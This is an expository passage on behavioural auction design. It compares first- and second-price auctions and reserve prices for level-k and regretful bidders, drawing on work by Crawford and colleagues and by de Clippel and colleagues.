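### Choosing a format for level-k bidders

In *Behaviorally Optimal Auction Design*, Crawford, Kugler and colleagues (2009) ask how a seller who knows the share of bidders at each level should treat level-k bidders. The seller can use this knowledge only in first-price auctions, because level-k bidders bid their values in second-price ones.

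In their most striking example, values start at $1 and the chance that a value exceeds v is roughly 1/v, so about half of all values are below $2 but a few are enormous. With a reserve of $1, an equilibrium bidder with a value of $1,000,000 bids $13.82, the average value of a rival with a lower value. A random L1 bidder with the same value thinks the rival is equally likely to bid any amount from the reserve to the highest possible value, so bids $500,000.50. A random L2 bidder with that value bids about $708, a truthful L1 bidder $1,000 and a truthful L2 bidder about $126.

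If no value can exceed $5,000, the seller earns about $2 on average from equilibrium bidders and about $7.50 from two random L1 bidders. Crawford and Iriberri's main estimates imply that about a third of pairs consist of two random L1 bidders. The seller would then average about $2.50 even if every other pair paid nothing, so a first-price auction beats the best second-price auction. Crawford and colleagues say that few real bidders with a value of $1,000,000 would bid as little as $13.82, so the equilibrium benchmark is doubtful here too.

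In this example every type overbids, so the choice of L0 affects the size of the gain but not its direction. That is not true in general. The next table shows average revenue without a reserve for two bidders with values between 0 and 100, under the two uneven distributions used earlier.

| Format and bidders | Mostly low values (a = 1/2) | Mostly high values (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price, all of the bidders below | 16.7 | 53.3 |
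| First-price, equilibrium | 16.7 | 53.3 |
| First-price, loser regret (α = 1) | 25.0 | 64.0 |
| First-price, random L1 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| First-price, random L2 | 16.7 | 46.8 |
| First-price, truthful L1 or L2 | 16.7 | 53.3 |

A seller facing random L1 bidders should choose a first-price auction if most values are low and a second-price auction if most are high. If L0 is truthful instead, the format makes no difference.

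The best reserve depends even more on L0. Crawford and colleagues assume that a random L0 bids only above the reserve, which their pilot experiments seemed to support. With uniform values, L1 then bids halfway between the reserve and its own value, so a higher reserve raises every bid. The best reserve is 44.7, which earns the seller 48.2, well above the equilibrium maximum of 41.7. Truthful L1 bidders instead bid half their value or the reserve, whichever is higher. Against them, the seller earns only 36.3 with the same reserve and 38.5 with the best one, 57.7. Bids and revenue are the same if L0 is random but ignores the reserve.

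Crawford and colleagues also describe an auction that could earn a seller unlimited revenue from L1 bidders. Values are uniform, and only a bid of exactly 100 can win. If one bidder bids 100, that bidder gets the object for free. If both do, a winner is picked at random and pays a huge amount M. An L1 bidder thinks the rival will almost certainly bid something else, so bids 100. When two L1 bidders meet, the winner therefore pays M. An L2 bidder foresees this and stays out. The seller can always raise expected revenue by raising M, so no auction is optimal. Crawford and colleagues doubt that this would work, because bidders might see 100 as an obvious bid, and L1 bidders would then stay out too.

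### What a designer can achieve without knowing the levels

de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, start from a plan that states, for every combination of values, who gets the object and what each person pays. They ask which plans a designer can carry out if the outcome must be the same whether each bidder is at level 1, level 2 or perhaps higher. The answer is almost exactly the plans that are possible in equilibrium.

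Suppose an auction carries out a plan at both levels. A level-2 bidder with value 80 who faces level-1 rivals could copy a level-2 bidder with value 60. Since the auction delivers the planned outcome in every case, copying would bring what the plan gives to a bidder with value 60. The bidder with value 80 prefers not to copy, so under the plan, honesty must be at least as good for that bidder as posing as someone with value 60. Economists call this condition incentive compatibility. It also limits a designer in equilibrium, though level-k requires a slightly stricter form. The argument requires no assumption about what L0 does.

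The condition fails when a seller profits from L1's mistake. With mostly low values, a random L1 bidder with value 90 bids 45 and earns 42.7 on average against another L1 bidder. The bidder would earn 46.5 by bidding 30, as if their value were 60. L1 doesn't notice this, but L2 does and bids 30, so the outcome depends on the level. With uniform values, no seller can guarantee more than 41.7 on average at every combination of levels. The seller can get the 48.2 in the earlier example only from certain bidders.

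A seller who cares about average revenue may not mind that bidders at different levels pay different amounts. But the seller must know how common each level is, and Crawford and Iriberri's estimates of these proportions changed greatly with their assumptions about errors.

L0 matters again when the designer has to build an auction that carries out a possible plan. If L0 bidders are truthful, the designer can just ask everyone for their value and apply the plan. If L0 bidders are random and values are private, de Clippel and colleagues propose that each bidder also send a number between −1 and 1. The designer uses a bidder's reported value only if that number is 0, and otherwise replaces it with a random draw from the true distribution of values. An L1 bidder expects rivals to send some other number, so they face the same odds as if their rivals had been honest, and their best choice is to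 report their value honestly and send a 0. Higher-level bidders expect others to do this, so they do it too. De Clippel and colleagues warn that 0 may be so prominent that L0 bidders would choose it too, and they want experiments to test such designs.

### If the seller has the wrong model

The soft floor is fairly safe. Under standard assumptions, it costs the seller nothing. With the risk aversion in the Cologne example, an opening price of 52 lowers revenue by 0.7, and one of 40 lowers it by 2.6. Against two random L2 bidders, the loss is 3.2. The experimental gains also do not depend on whether people accept because of regret, although a seller who used the regret model to choose the opening price would have set it too low.

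Level-k advice is riskier because a wrong guess about L0 can turn a gain into a loss. In a first-price auction, a reserve of 44.7 beats the standard optimum by 6.5 against one kind of L1 bidder but falls short of it by 5.4 against the other. De Clippel and colleagues' limit holds for any L0, but it only establishes what the seller cannot achieve. *Continuous level-k mechanism design* (de Clippel and colleagues, 2023) shows that making a design for level-k bidders tolerate small errors in the designer's model adds almost no requirements, whereas the same tolerance is very demanding in equilibrium. This result does not cover bidders who do not reason in levels.

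Under both models, a seller should run a first-price auction when values are mostly low. When values are mostly high, only the regret model favors one. A seller who follows the regret model in that case but faces random L1 bidders earns 40 instead of 53.3, while a seller who follows level-k but faces regretful bidders earns 53.3 instead of 64. An English auction with the standard reserve gives up the chance of earning 64, but both models predict the same bids in it, and people in the laboratory learn to make those bids.
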